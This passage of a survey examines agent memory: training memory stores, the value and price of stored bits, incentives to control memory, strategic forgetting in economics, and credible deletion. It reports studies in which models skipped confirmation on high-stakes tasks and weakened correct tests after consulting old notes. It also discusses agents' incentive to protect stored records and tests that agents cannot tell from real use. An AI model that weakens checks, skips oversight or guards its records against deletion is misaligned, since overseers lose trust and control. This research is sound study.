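The same training methods work with different kinds of store. Jiang and colleagues applied MemCon to five stores, including a plain list of past attempts, a set of summaries and a library of skills, and it raised success on household tasks by 4.5 to 8.2 points with each one. Yu and colleagues added their context tools and training to three other memory systems. Those systems' average scores rose by 4 to 7 points, to within about 3 points of AgeMem's. This suggests that the training matters more than the exact format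 of the records.

Changing the language model raises a different problem, because one model may have to read what another wrote. In a pilot experiment for *Rosetta Memory*, different models processed the same material, and their answers diverged more as the number of models grew from two to seven. Models also answered differently when similar memories were worded differently.

Yang and colleagues therefore train two additional language models. One writes records, given a profile of the model that produced the action, and the other rewrites the store for the model that will read it. They run tasks in which the main model changes between steps, keep the most successful runs, and train the two operators to imitate what they did in those runs. To measure how much the operators help each model L, they calculate

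gain(L) = reward with the trained operators − reward when L sees every record unedited

The subtraction keeps a strong model from making the operators look better than they are. Training then samples models with small gains more often. For example, if the strength of this preference is set to 10, a model with no gain is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as one with a gain of 0.1, other things being equal.

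Yang and colleagues report that the method consistently beats the alternatives on three sets of Wikipedia questions and still works when a model from outside the training pool takes over. The test sets were small, with 159, 67 and 62 questions. Each run starts with an empty store and lasts for one question, so the tests don't cover a store that passes from one model to its successor after months of use.

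### When plain retrieval is enough

Simpler methods often match trained memory on individual tasks. On the benchmark of very long texts, Mem-α had the best average but led on only five of nine tasks. On questions about long chat histories, retrieving two original chunks scored 0.581, compared with 0.520 for the trained store. On three classification tasks, a model that read up to 32,000 tokens did best, even though this was only about a quarter of the text. Mem-α's store also wasn't very compact, averaging 129,000 tokens for texts of about 207,000.

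Memory can also help little or do harm. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, MemCon with GPT-4.1-mini scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, and the same agents without a store scored between 67.5% and 69.5%. On household tasks, the agent succeeded 43.3% of the time without a store and 32.8% with a store of summaries. The learned controller raised success with the store only to 37.3%. On GAIA, a set of difficult questions for AI assistants, MemCon beat fixed retrieval by about two questions out of 165, a difference too small to rule out chance.

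Prompted systems have also kept improving. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini without further training to decide whether to add, merge or skip each new record. After answering a question, the model strengthens or weakens the links between the records it retrieved. The system answered 76.0% of questions correctly on the benchmark that Memory-R1 used, compared with 64.6% for Mem0.

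That is higher than Memory-R1's 62.7%, but the two studies used different language models and separate evaluations. Mem0 scored 45.7% in the Memory-R1 study and 64.6% in the other. This 19-point difference is larger than Memory-R1's 17-point gain over Mem0, so a trained store has to be compared with a prompted store that runs on the same model.

The choice also depends on what a developer can train. Developers who use a commercial model through an online service usually can't change its weights, but they can give it a prompted store, a small separate writer like Mem-α's, or a controller like MemCon. Mem-α's writer took three days to train on 32 high-end processors. MemCon needs no training before use and no extra language-model calls to make its choices, but it has to learn on the user's own tasks. It took about 30 of the household tasks to settle on a policy.

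## What an agent gains by controlling its own memory

MemCon's household agent did worse with a store of summaries than with no store. This can't happen to an agent that makes the best possible use of its memory, provided that using the memory takes no resources, the agent's aims stay the same, and no other players are involved. If its aims change or there are other players, even such an agent can do worse with memory than without it.

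### Free memory can't lower the best score

Take any policy that uses k memory states and give the agent one more. The agent can follow exactly the same rules and never enter the new state. Its actions and rewards then have the same probabilities as before, so the larger problem always contains a policy worth just as much. This is true of the best k-state policy too, so

V*(k + 1) ≥ V*(k)

where V*(k) is the expected reward of the best policy with k memory states. One state is the same as no memory, so the result covers every size from there up. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, call the gain from perfect recall the value of recall and find that it has no upper limit in general.

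The proof assumes that storing and reading carry no penalty, that the memory affects the world only through the agent's own later actions, and that the agent can ignore what it has stored. It compares the best policies, which training may not find.

Language-model agents often break the last two assumptions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave a model a library of short programs it had written during earlier tasks. Before training, the model completed 30.7% of tasks with the library and 34.7% with the library empty, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. After training with their method, SAGE, it completed 72.0% with the library and 71.4% with the library empty.

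Training doesn't always stop extra text in memory from hurting an agent's performance. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called LaMer to retry a task after failing, using its written reflections on earlier attempts. At Minesweeper, it succeeded 80.5% of the time with the reflections alone, but only 74.4% when it could also see the full record of those attempts, which a perfect reader would have ignored.

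### The price of a bit

In the one-bit note example, the first bit of memory raises the expected reward by 0.35 and the second by 0.15. If storing each bit subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, the agent should store two bits when the penalty is below 0.15, one when it is between 0.15 and 0.35, and none when it is higher. More generally, if the question is about a with probability p, and p is at least one half, the first bit adds p/2 to the expected reward and the second adds (1 − p)/2, so the second bit adds less when the question is more predictable.

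These values change with how the agent will use the note:

- With a discount factor of 0.9 and a wait of ten steps, the first bit is worth only 0.35 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.12, when the agent writes it.
- If the question comes only half the time, the bit is worth 0.175.
- If the same note helps with ten separate questions, it is worth 3.5, leaving discounting aside.

A note is worth nothing if it repeats what the agent will see anyway. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how much to eat. If the program can see the user's step count, it gains nothing from an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. Likewise, if the agent in the note example will see *a* again with the question, it should store *b*, which is worth 0.15.

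Penalizing each write, instead of penalizing the agent for having a memory at all, can change what the agent should store. Suppose a blank note is free and the agent loses c only when it makes a mark. If it marks the note whenever a is 1, it loses c half the time and earns 0.85 − c/2. If it marks the note only when both bits are 1, it loses c a quarter of the time and earns 0.75 − c/4. The first rule is better when c is below 0.4, and the second when c is between 0.4 and 1. With a blank note the agent answers 0 to everything, so (1, 1) is the only pair it would always get wrong. As c rises, that pair is therefore the last one it should stop recording.

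### The path from a write to a reward

The price of a bit measures what a memory is worth. A related concept identifies which things an agent could use to raise its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X for an agent that makes one decision, D. Suppose X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while D's other effects stayed the same. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). The agent has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation and some d for which

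E[U(X_d) | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

Their main example is a program that recommends posts to a user. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so a program that maximizes clicks may have an incentive to influence opinions. The definition leaves out side effects that don't affect utility and things the agent can't influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but usually can't make that happen.

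There is a simple test on the influence diagram: an incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. For memory, the path is

write → stored content → later action → utility

The test is for diagrams with one decision, but this diagram has two, the write and the later action. Everitt and colleagues mention a standard workaround of fixing the policy for the later decision in advance. The later action then becomes an ordinary chance node.

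Suppose the reading rule is to answer every question with the stored bit, and the agent sees that a is 0 and b is 1. Storing 0 earns 0.7 and storing 1 earns 0.3, so the agent has an incentive to control what it stores. If the reading rule is to guess every time, storing either bit earns 0.5, so there is no incentive. The diagram has the same arrows in both cases, so it shows only that an incentive is possible. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Under the first rule, if both bits are 0, storing 0 earns 1 and storing 1 earns 0, a difference of 1 instead of 0.4.

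Fixing the reading rule leaves out part of the problem, because the agent normally has to choose both the writing rule and the reading rule. van Merwijk and colleagues' test for the value of information allows several decisions, but only in "soluble" diagrams, where the agent can choose its rules in some order without knowing the ones earlier in that order. Writing a note and then reading it fails this condition in both orders, because the best choice of each rule depends on the other.

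Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that passes the same test on the diagram. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would just as willingly take another action that was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. One could test for this by guaranteeing that the load-unload cart's memory bit would always be set on time. A cart that had been setting the bit to find its way back would then stop using a step to set it.

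### How far the reward reaches

Training can teach an agent to store information for later tasks only if it counts the rewards from those tasks. Suppose an agent does a series of tasks with the same memory store, and writing a record lowers its reward by 0.1 now but raises its reward on the next task by 0.35. If training counts only the current task, it discourages the write. If the write did not lower the current reward, this training would neither encourage nor discourage it, and the agent would keep information useful for later only by accident. If training gives the next task's reward a weight of w, the write increases the weighted total when 0.35w is more than 0.1, so w must be above about 0.29.

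MemCon's standard credit rule has this limit. Jiang and colleagues, who built MemCon, note that showing the controller the size of the store in later tasks can help with later decisions but doesn't remove the limit.

*Learning What to Remember* compares short and long reach directly. A model reads a scientific paper in pieces and rewrites a memory of at most 256 tokens after each one, while a second, fixed model uses the memory to extract information. Let F(t, j) be how well the second model does on piece j with the memory as it stood after rewrite t. The full method's credit for rewrite t, called its memory gain, is

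Σ [F(t, j) − F(t − 1, j)], summed over the current piece and every later one

Suppose the first rewrite stores a fact that takes up space and lowers the score on piece 1 by 0.1, but raises the score on piece 3 by 0.4. Its memory gain is 0.3. A short-sighted variant credits each rewrite only with its effect on the current piece, so the first rewrite gets −0.1. By the time piece 3 arrives, the fact is in the memory both before and after the latest rewrite, so its effect on the two scores cancels and no rewrite gets credit for the 0.4 gain.

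In the experiment, the short-sighted variant often produced rewrites that helped at first but hurt later, or the reverse. The full method produced fewer rewrites that helped at first but hurt later, and it was the only variant that consistently beat having no memory. It scored 26.5 out of 100 on finding relations between items in a paper, compared with 18.0 with no memory and 15.5 with an untrained writer. Its memory averaged 43 tokens, compared with 202 for the untrained writer.

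When the reward spans tasks, the agent gains from storing anything that improves later runs. Instructions for those runs can be worth as much as facts. The agent also gains by protecting records it relies on. If a record is worth 0.35 in each of ten remaining tasks and has a one-in-five chance of being lost before the first, protecting it is worth up to 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. If the agent could rewrite the record for 0.1, protecting it would be worth only 0.02. The incentive to protect is therefore strongest for information the agent can't recover.

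### A short reach may not stay short

A developer might limit the reward to the current task to avoid these incentives, but that may not be enough. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an incentive that is present, because the behavior would raise performance, from one that the learning method reveals to the learner. They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

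| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted total only if the discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the factor to zero, and agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient method almost always learned to defect. Then they added an outer loop that trained many agents at once and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each was still learning only from its immediate reward.

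Q-learning sometimes failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Its last move usually matched its current one, so cooperating appeared to earn more than it did.

The agent in this game can't see its previous move, so the experiment is about influence on later rewards rather than memory itself. But the same thing could happen with a memory store if a developer rewarded each write only for helping with the current task, then kept whichever version of the agent did best over many tasks with the same store. That choice would favor writes that help later tasks.

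Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by moving agents between copies of the game, so that a different agent got the benefit of each cooperative move. The method didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

### When the writer and reader have different rewards

In many systems, one model writes the records and another reads them, and the two may learn from different questions. In the note example, questions in actual use are about a 70% of the time. The table shows what happens if the writer or the reader earns rewards on a different mix, assuming the reader knows what the stored bit means and guesses when it has no reason to do better:

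| Writer earns reward on | Reader earns reward on | What the writer stores | Share of answers right in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual mix | The actual mix | a | 0.85 |
| Questions about a only | The actual mix | a | 0.85 |
| Questions about b only | The actual mix | b | 0.65 |
| Questions about b only | Questions about a only | b, if anything | 0.5 |

In the second row, the rewards differ but the agent loses nothing, because *a* is the right thing to store anyway. In the third row, the agent loses *a* and 0.20 of the reward. In the last row, the writer stores something the reader has no reason to use, so the memory is worthless.

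The loss can appear suddenly, since a writer trained on questions that are 51% about *a* will store *a*, while one trained on questions that are 49% about *a* will store *b*. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists uncertainty about later questions among the main obstacles to training memory.

A writer's reward can also depend on something other than answers. According to *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), the MemCoE system rewards the writer both for the final answer and for following a guideline about what to store, and the second reward doesn't depend on whether a record contributed evidence. That reward encourages the writer to store whatever fits the guideline, even if no reader uses it.

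### Do trained agents write for later runs?

SAGE is one of the closest tests of what an agent gains by controlling its own memory. In training, the agent does two similar tasks in a row and can reuse programs from the first in the second. It earns an extra point on the first task if it completes both and the second uses a program from the first. On test sets of three similar tasks, the trained agent completed all three in 60.7% of sets, compared with 55.4% for an agent rewarded only for task outcomes. When Wang and colleagues emptied the first agent's program library, its completion rate fell to 54.8%.

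So the agent learned to write programs that helped with later tasks. But the bonus directly rewarded reuse, and the later tasks were close variants of the earlier ones. The experiment provides little evidence about what an agent would store if it received only the ordinary rewards of later, less similar tasks.

LaMer has no such bonus. Each attempt gets credit for rewards on later attempts, with a weight of 0.6 per attempt, and the agent's reflections learn from the reward on the next one. These are the success rates, compared with the best ordinary training method:

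| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On two of the three tasks, LaMer did worse at first and better later, as one would expect if it used the first attempt to gather information. Reflections mattered most in Sokoban, where success fell to 34.8% when the agent had full records of its attempts but no reflections. Removing them made no difference in the shopping task. However, all the attempts start from the same position, and the software asks for a reflection after each failure. LaMer therefore learned what to write for another try at the same task, but it did not learn to decide whether something was worth writing down for a different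 task.

What an agent writes to memory can also change its later runs, even when the agent isn't rewarded for that effect. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) compared six frontier models, including Claude and GPT-5.6 models, with and without notes from earlier sessions. After users asked them to skip confirmation on minor coding chores, the models also skipped it on simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated tests led them to weaken correct tests that had caught real faults. The problem arose both when the models wrote overly general notes and when they applied notes too broadly.

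*Useful memories become faulty* reports a similar failure. An agent that kept consolidating its old memories produced overgeneralized entries about five times as often as one that consolidated from scratch. One such entry recommended heating for tasks that change a substance's state, although many of those tasks require cooling. These failures are side effects, not instrumental control incentives, so finding that a note changed a later run doesn't show that the agent had anything to gain from that change.

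There is little direct evidence that agents write in order to influence unrelated later runs or protect the records they rely on. SAGE's reward covers only the next similar task, LaMer's covers a retry, and the one in *Learning What to Remember* ends with the document. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would still write a record that was guaranteed to exist anyway. Many current systems may also give such behavior little chance to develop after release because, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out, feedback usually changes what is in the store but not the policy that writes to it.

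## When forgetting pays

An agent can do better by remembering less if its aims change between making a plan and carrying it out, as people's often do, or if other players adjust to what it knows, as buyers and sellers do. If neither is the case, a better memory can't hurt an agent that uses it perfectly.

### A later self with different aims

Suppose a person will be offered a pleasure worth 1, such as a cigarette, that also carries a health risk. The expected harm is 3 times the risk and comes much later. When the offer arrives, the person gives future harm only half its weight, and so indulges if 1.5 times the risk is less than 1, meaning the risk is below 2/3. A day earlier, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future and get the same weight, so the person approves of indulging only if the risk is below 1/3. Economists treat the person at these two times as separate selves who disagree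 whenever the risk is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Now let the risk be either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability:

| What the later self knows | Value of indulging to the later self | What the later self does | Result for the earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average risk of 0.7) | −0.05 | Abstains | 0 |
| The risk is 0.5 | 0.25 | Indulges | −0.5 |
| The risk is 0.9 | −0.35 | Abstains | 0 |

If the person takes the test and remembers the result, the earlier self loses 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average. If the person never takes the test, the earlier self loses nothing. The earlier self should therefore turn down the test, even though it is free and perfectly accurate.

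In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study a person who can keep learning about such a harm at no cost. They show that the person may deliberately stop learning at certain beliefs, because more evidence could lead a future self to consume. Every self in their model has successors to restrain and does better by stopping there than by learning everything. The later self in the example above would rather know, because it has no successors. They apply the model to smoking and cite studies suggesting that most people overestimate its health risks. Smokers who overestimate the risks have a reason not to look up the real figures.

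Ignorance helps only if the uninformed later self does what the earlier self wants. If the possible risks were 0.2 and 0.9, the average would be 0.55, and an uninformed later self would indulge, which the earlier self values at −0.65. An informed later self would indulge only when the risk is 0.2, which the earlier self values at 0.2 on average.

People also avoid information for the opposite reason, to give themselves an excuse to indulge. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, reported in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58% of subjects ignored free information about calories, and the at-risk subjects ate significantly more as a result.

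### A missing record is evidence

Suppose the person has already taken the test, and the result was 0.5. It is too late to avoid learning it, but the person could still choose to forget it.

This fails if the later self knows the person's habits. If the person erases a result of 0.5 but keeps a result of 0.9, a later self that finds no record will infer that the result was 0.5 and indulge, just as it would have with the record.

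To make the blank uninformative, the person must also erase results that there was no reason to hide. If the person always erases 0.5 and keeps 0.9 with probability k, the average risk when there is no record is

(1.4 − 0.9k) ÷ (2 − k)

This is above 2/3 only if k is below 2/7, so the person must erase more than 5/7 of the 0.9 results.

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, build a general model of managed memory on this reasoning. In their main case the later self gives up too easily on work that pays off later, so the earlier self may want to hide bad news about the person's ability. Let q be the chance that there was no bad news, and λ the chance that the person remembers bad news when there was some. If no bad news comes to mind, the probability that there really was none is

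r = q ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)]

With q at one half, r is 1 for a person who never erases bad news and 1/2 for a person who always does.

Take a project that is worth 1 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 0.4 for a person who received bad news and 0.8 for one who didn't. The effort costs a random amount between 0 and 1, which the person learns just before deciding, and the later self gives future rewards three-quarters of their weight. After remembered bad news, the later self works if the cost is below 0.3, while the earlier self would like it to work up to 0.4. Two opposite habits can each sustain themselves:

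- **Honesty.** A person who never erases bad news takes a blank memory to mean a 0.8 chance of success, and works up to a cost of 0.6. Erasing bad news would add some useful effort (costs from 0.3 to 0.4) but more wasted effort (0.4 to 0.6), for a net loss of 0.015. So the person stays honest.
- **Denial.** A person who always erases bad news takes a blank to mean a 0.6 chance, and works up to 0.45. Erasing now wastes little effort and gains about 0.004, so the person keeps doing it.

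Denial is the much worse habit here. A person in denial who never had any bad news can't be sure of that, so they give up when the cost is between 0.45 and 0.6. This loses about 0.041, eleven times what denial gains after bad news. Bénabou and Tirole find that denial helps on average only if such doubts rarely stop the person from doing something worthwhile. A person stuck in denial may therefore want a way to prevent it. They quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down every fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones.

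Selective erasing is easier when the later self is naive, or when a blank has an innocent explanation. *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2021) studies a person whose aims don't change but who cares directly about their own beliefs, for example by enjoying optimism. If the person can record everything, a skeptical later self reads a blank as bad news, and for many kinds of preference there is an equilibrium in which the person remembers everything. If recording sometimes fails by accident, the later self can't be fully skeptical, and some selective forgetting always follows in the model. For selective erasing to work in the smoking example, more than five in seven of the 0.9 results would have to disappear by accident.

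The evidence that people manage their memories is better than the evidence that they do it for self-control. *Optimal Memory Retention with Learning from Forgetting* (Görgülü, 2025) shows people making an effort to remember. Participants paid for time to study word pairs, planned to buy more when they expected a longer gap, and bought more after a quiz showed that they had forgotten more than they predicted. Hagenbach and Koessler cite experiments by Zimmermann and by Chew and colleagues in which people strategically forgot negative feedback, but protecting their self-image would explain this just as well as self-discipline does. Schooler, in *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans*, argues that human memory is too good for people to rely on erasing it. The surest way to avoid knowing something is therefore not to learn it, since someone who has had a positive HIV test, for example, is unlikely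 to forget it.

### Forgetting in front of other players

When other players are involved, forgetting can benefit an agent even if its aims never change, because the others respond to it. They can only respond if they believe the agent forgets, so forgetting in private brings no such benefit.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, add an option to forget to an ordinary game with perfect recall. Before any of his moves, a player may take an imaginary pill, once. The pill has to meet five conditions:

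1. A player who doesn't take it remembers everything as before, and he always knows whether he took it.
2. It can only remove distinctions. Anything he can tell apart after taking it, he could already tell apart in the original game.
3. The order of his decision points stays consistent: if one comes before a second and the second before a third, the first comes before the third.
4. If he forgets something, he can't remember it later.
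5. The effect is the same whenever he takes it, so he can also take it in advance to forget something he hasn't seen yet.

The pill doesn't change anyone's payoffs directly, and the other players see him take it. In effect, he publicly adopts a writing rule that gives several histories the same memory state.

One example, credited to Wei Dai, is a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer will pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper with a memory charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 if he didn't. The customer anticipates this and buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him. The shopkeeper earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who visibly forgets each customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5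 on average.

A binding promise to keep the price at 0.5 would earn the shopkeeper just as much, which is why Schlegel and Sun describe forgetting as a substitute for commitment. But the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a bigger change than the shopkeeper's extra 0.05.

In bargaining, forgetting can protect an agent from pressure. Suppose a carpet seller asks $10,000 for a rug and a buyer offers $4,000. Each might be the stubborn type who never gives in, so each holds out to look stubborn, and both lose time. Now suppose the buyer takes a pill that makes him forget how long they have been bargaining. The seller can no longer convince him of his stubbornness by holding out, so he has no reason to wait. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the seller gives in and the buyer pays $4,000. They analyze only the case where one side can forget. If both sides could,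 neither could persuade the other by holding out, and the deadlock might get worse.

Sometimes forgetting helps only when players do it together. In another example, a gang kills business owners who offer it too little, so that later owners will pay more. An owner gains nothing if he alone forgets the earlier murders, since the gang would still kill him to frighten the rest. If all the owners publicly forget, the gang can no longer build a reputation, and there is an equilibrium in which it accepts low payments.

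### Selling information

The clearest use of credible forgetting is in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they already have it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

Suppose a piece of information is genuine half the time and worthless otherwise. If it is genuine, it is worth 10 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, who knows which kind it is. These are the results when it is genuine:

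| Arrangement | What happens | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | The buyer offers at most 5, and the seller refuses | 6 | 0 |
| Inspection | The buyer would take the information for free, so the seller doesn't show it | 6 | 0 |
| Inspection with credible forgetting | They trade at a price between 6 and 10, such as 8 | 8 | 2 |

Without inspection, the buyer shouldn't even offer 5, because only sellers with worthless information would accept. If the buyer can inspect the information but forgets it unless it pays, pretending that genuine information is worthless would save the price of 8 but lose something worth 10.

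In Schlegel and Sun's version, a spy sells a list of names, and the order of the steps matters. The buyer pays an intermediary and then checks the list. If the list is no good, the spy returns the money, but only after the buyer takes the pill to forget the names. The buyer can also require the spy to forget the names after a sale, so the spy can't resell them.

No such pill exists, but programs can negotiate for people. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes running the buyer's and seller's programs inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and can prove what code it is running. The environment releases the information and the payment if the programs agree, and deletes everything if they don't. In the paper's model, the two sides split the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of 8 in this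 example. The programs may make mistakes, but a budget cap limits how much the buyer can overpay, and the seller's program rejects offers that are too low.

Cryptography also lets a seller prove that information has some property without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know what to ask. For example, a seller could deliver an elephant to a buyer who wants a forklift but asks only for proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on little gasoline.

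The same method could protect personal information. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for blood donors. People may be more willing to disclose their medical history if the system deletes what it learns about everyone it turns down.

### Hidden copies and attacks on the hardware

A buyer could promise to forget and secretly keep a copy. Schlegel and Sun accept that software could do this, and they rely on secure hardware to prevent it. The protection doesn't have to be perfect for a sale to happen. If the buyer can keep a copy with probability h, refusing to pay is worth 10h on average, so the buyer will pay at most 10 × (1 − h). The seller needs at least 6, so a sale is possible as long as h is no more than 0.4. If h is 0.2, the price has to be between 6 and 8.

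Researchers have broken into secure hardware before, for example by timing how a processor uses its memory. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that k providers would have to collude to read it. Suppose each breach has an independent chance p of detection, and a provider pays a penalty C if anyone detects the collusion. Collusion then doesn't pay if the secret is worth less than

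k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] ÷ (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at one half, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to C, and three providers can hold one worth up to 21C. This assumes that someone actually collects the penalties. If the secret is worth more than the limit, the seller can still disclose part of it. (Whether a system can verifiably delete something in the first place is a separate technical problem.)

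### Leaks through behavior

Deleting a record doesn't remove what the other side has already inferred. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a language model a written description of a consumer and had it shop for that person. Sellers could infer almost exactly how much the consumer would pay from the conversation alone, even though the model never stated it. Alavi and Nozari argue that better prompts can't fix this, because the agent needs the description to do its job.

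The outcome can leak information too, for the same reason that a missing health record does. A buyer who took the pill and got the money back can conclude that the information was worthless, since the buyer would have bought anything genuine. That conclusion is harmless here, but Stephenson and colleagues point out that knowing something is possible can itself be valuable. During the Second World War, the news that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have saved rival programs a lot of wasted work. Forgetting the method doesn't protect that kind of secret if the buyer still remembers that the method worked.

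### Taking advantage of the forgetful

An agent that forgets is also easier to exploit. A buyer who has forgotten a worthless offer may spend time inspecting it again, and a shopkeeper who forgets every customer also forgets which ones cheated. Berker and colleagues show that the value of recall has no upper limit, so the loss from forgetting can be arbitrarily large in some games.

Schlegel and Sun's pill helps because it lets the player choose what to forget. The buyer could forget the content of an offer but keep a mark showing that it has rejected this seller before, much like the breeder's chalk mark. The mark would have to contain too little to be useful as information.

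Others may also want an agent to forget because it benefits them. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* notes that safety tests in simulation work only if an AI agent can't distinguish them from real use, so the agent must forget whether it has been in a simulation before. This helps the testers, but the agent may be less able to achieve its own aims.

### How language models respond to a promise of deletion

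Credible forgetting changes nothing unless the other side believes in it and acts on that belief. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this in the board game Diplomacy. They expected language models to form more alliances if the software deleted failed negotiations. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances and sent fewer messages.

Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models hadn't recognized the protection, so they ran a simpler test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question. Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as the judge, scoring how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. These are the averages over 2,000 runs:

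| What the prompt contained | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment was not secure | 0.30 |
| A claim that it was secure | 0.45 |
| The claim and a successful security check | 0.47 |
| The claim and a failed security check | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. A successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but three models disclosed less, and GPT-4o's disclosure fell by 71%. On average, an unsupported claim raised disclosure much more than the proof meant to support it.

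The experiment suggests that sellers' agents like these would often hold back information even when the buyer really would forget it. It doesn't measure whether forgetting leads to more or better deals, because the security checks were simulated and each run ended after a single reply.

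## Whether stored information can be removed

In the memory-augmented problem, the agent can delete information with a single write that replaces its memory state. Its later choices then can't depend on the old value unless that value has already affected the environment. Deletion is harder in a language-model agent's store because the model keeps writing new records based on old ones, and deleting a record leaves the ones derived from it in place. Trained delete operations don't solve this problem, because they are optimized to improve later answers, while credible forgetting requires making the information unrecoverable.

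### One door code in six places

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, follow a secret through a store. Alice tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200, and later asks it to forget the message. By then the code may be in six places:

| Place | How the code got there | Why it can outlast the message |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Alice typed it | The database frees the space but may not overwrite it |
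| Extracted fact | The agent noted the code that evening | It is a separate record |
| Daily summary | The agent summarized the day | It is a separate record, mixed with other events |
| Profile | A week later, the agent drew on the summary | Its direct source is the summary, not the message |
| Search index | The software turned each record into a list of numbers | The index may only mark the entry as deleted, and the numbers reveal much of the text |
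| Backup | The system copied its files overnight | Deleting a live record doesn't change old copies |

They also tested mem0, the prompted memory store that Memory-R1 was compared with, on six messages containing three secrets. Deleting every matching memory left no live record of the secrets, but all three were still in the files, partly because mem0 copies the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

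Cleaning the files may not be enough either. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that the model's weights may contain the same information, or the agent may look it up again with its tools.

### Asking an agent to forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bemula, a benchmark that tests whether agents forget information when users ask them to. It has 50 long synthetic conversations with 135 requests to forget something, such as a single fact, everything medical, or a conclusion that follows from other facts. Each conversation has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the control version, so it can't score well by never storing anything.

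The benchmark also checks whether the system still knows unrelated facts, can learn a new fact of the same kind, and resists attempts to extract the deleted one. These are some of the results, in percent:

| System and model | Recalled the fact in the control version | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction | Requests passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |
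| No store, full conversation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0 |
| A-MEM, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 | 0 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0 |

The best system passed two of the 135 requests. The pass mark is very strict, since each request involves about 15 questions and one wrong answer fails the whole request. A system that got each question right 90% of the time would pass only about a fifth of requests if its errors were independent. But the separate scores are poor too, so strictness isn't the main reason for the low pass rate.

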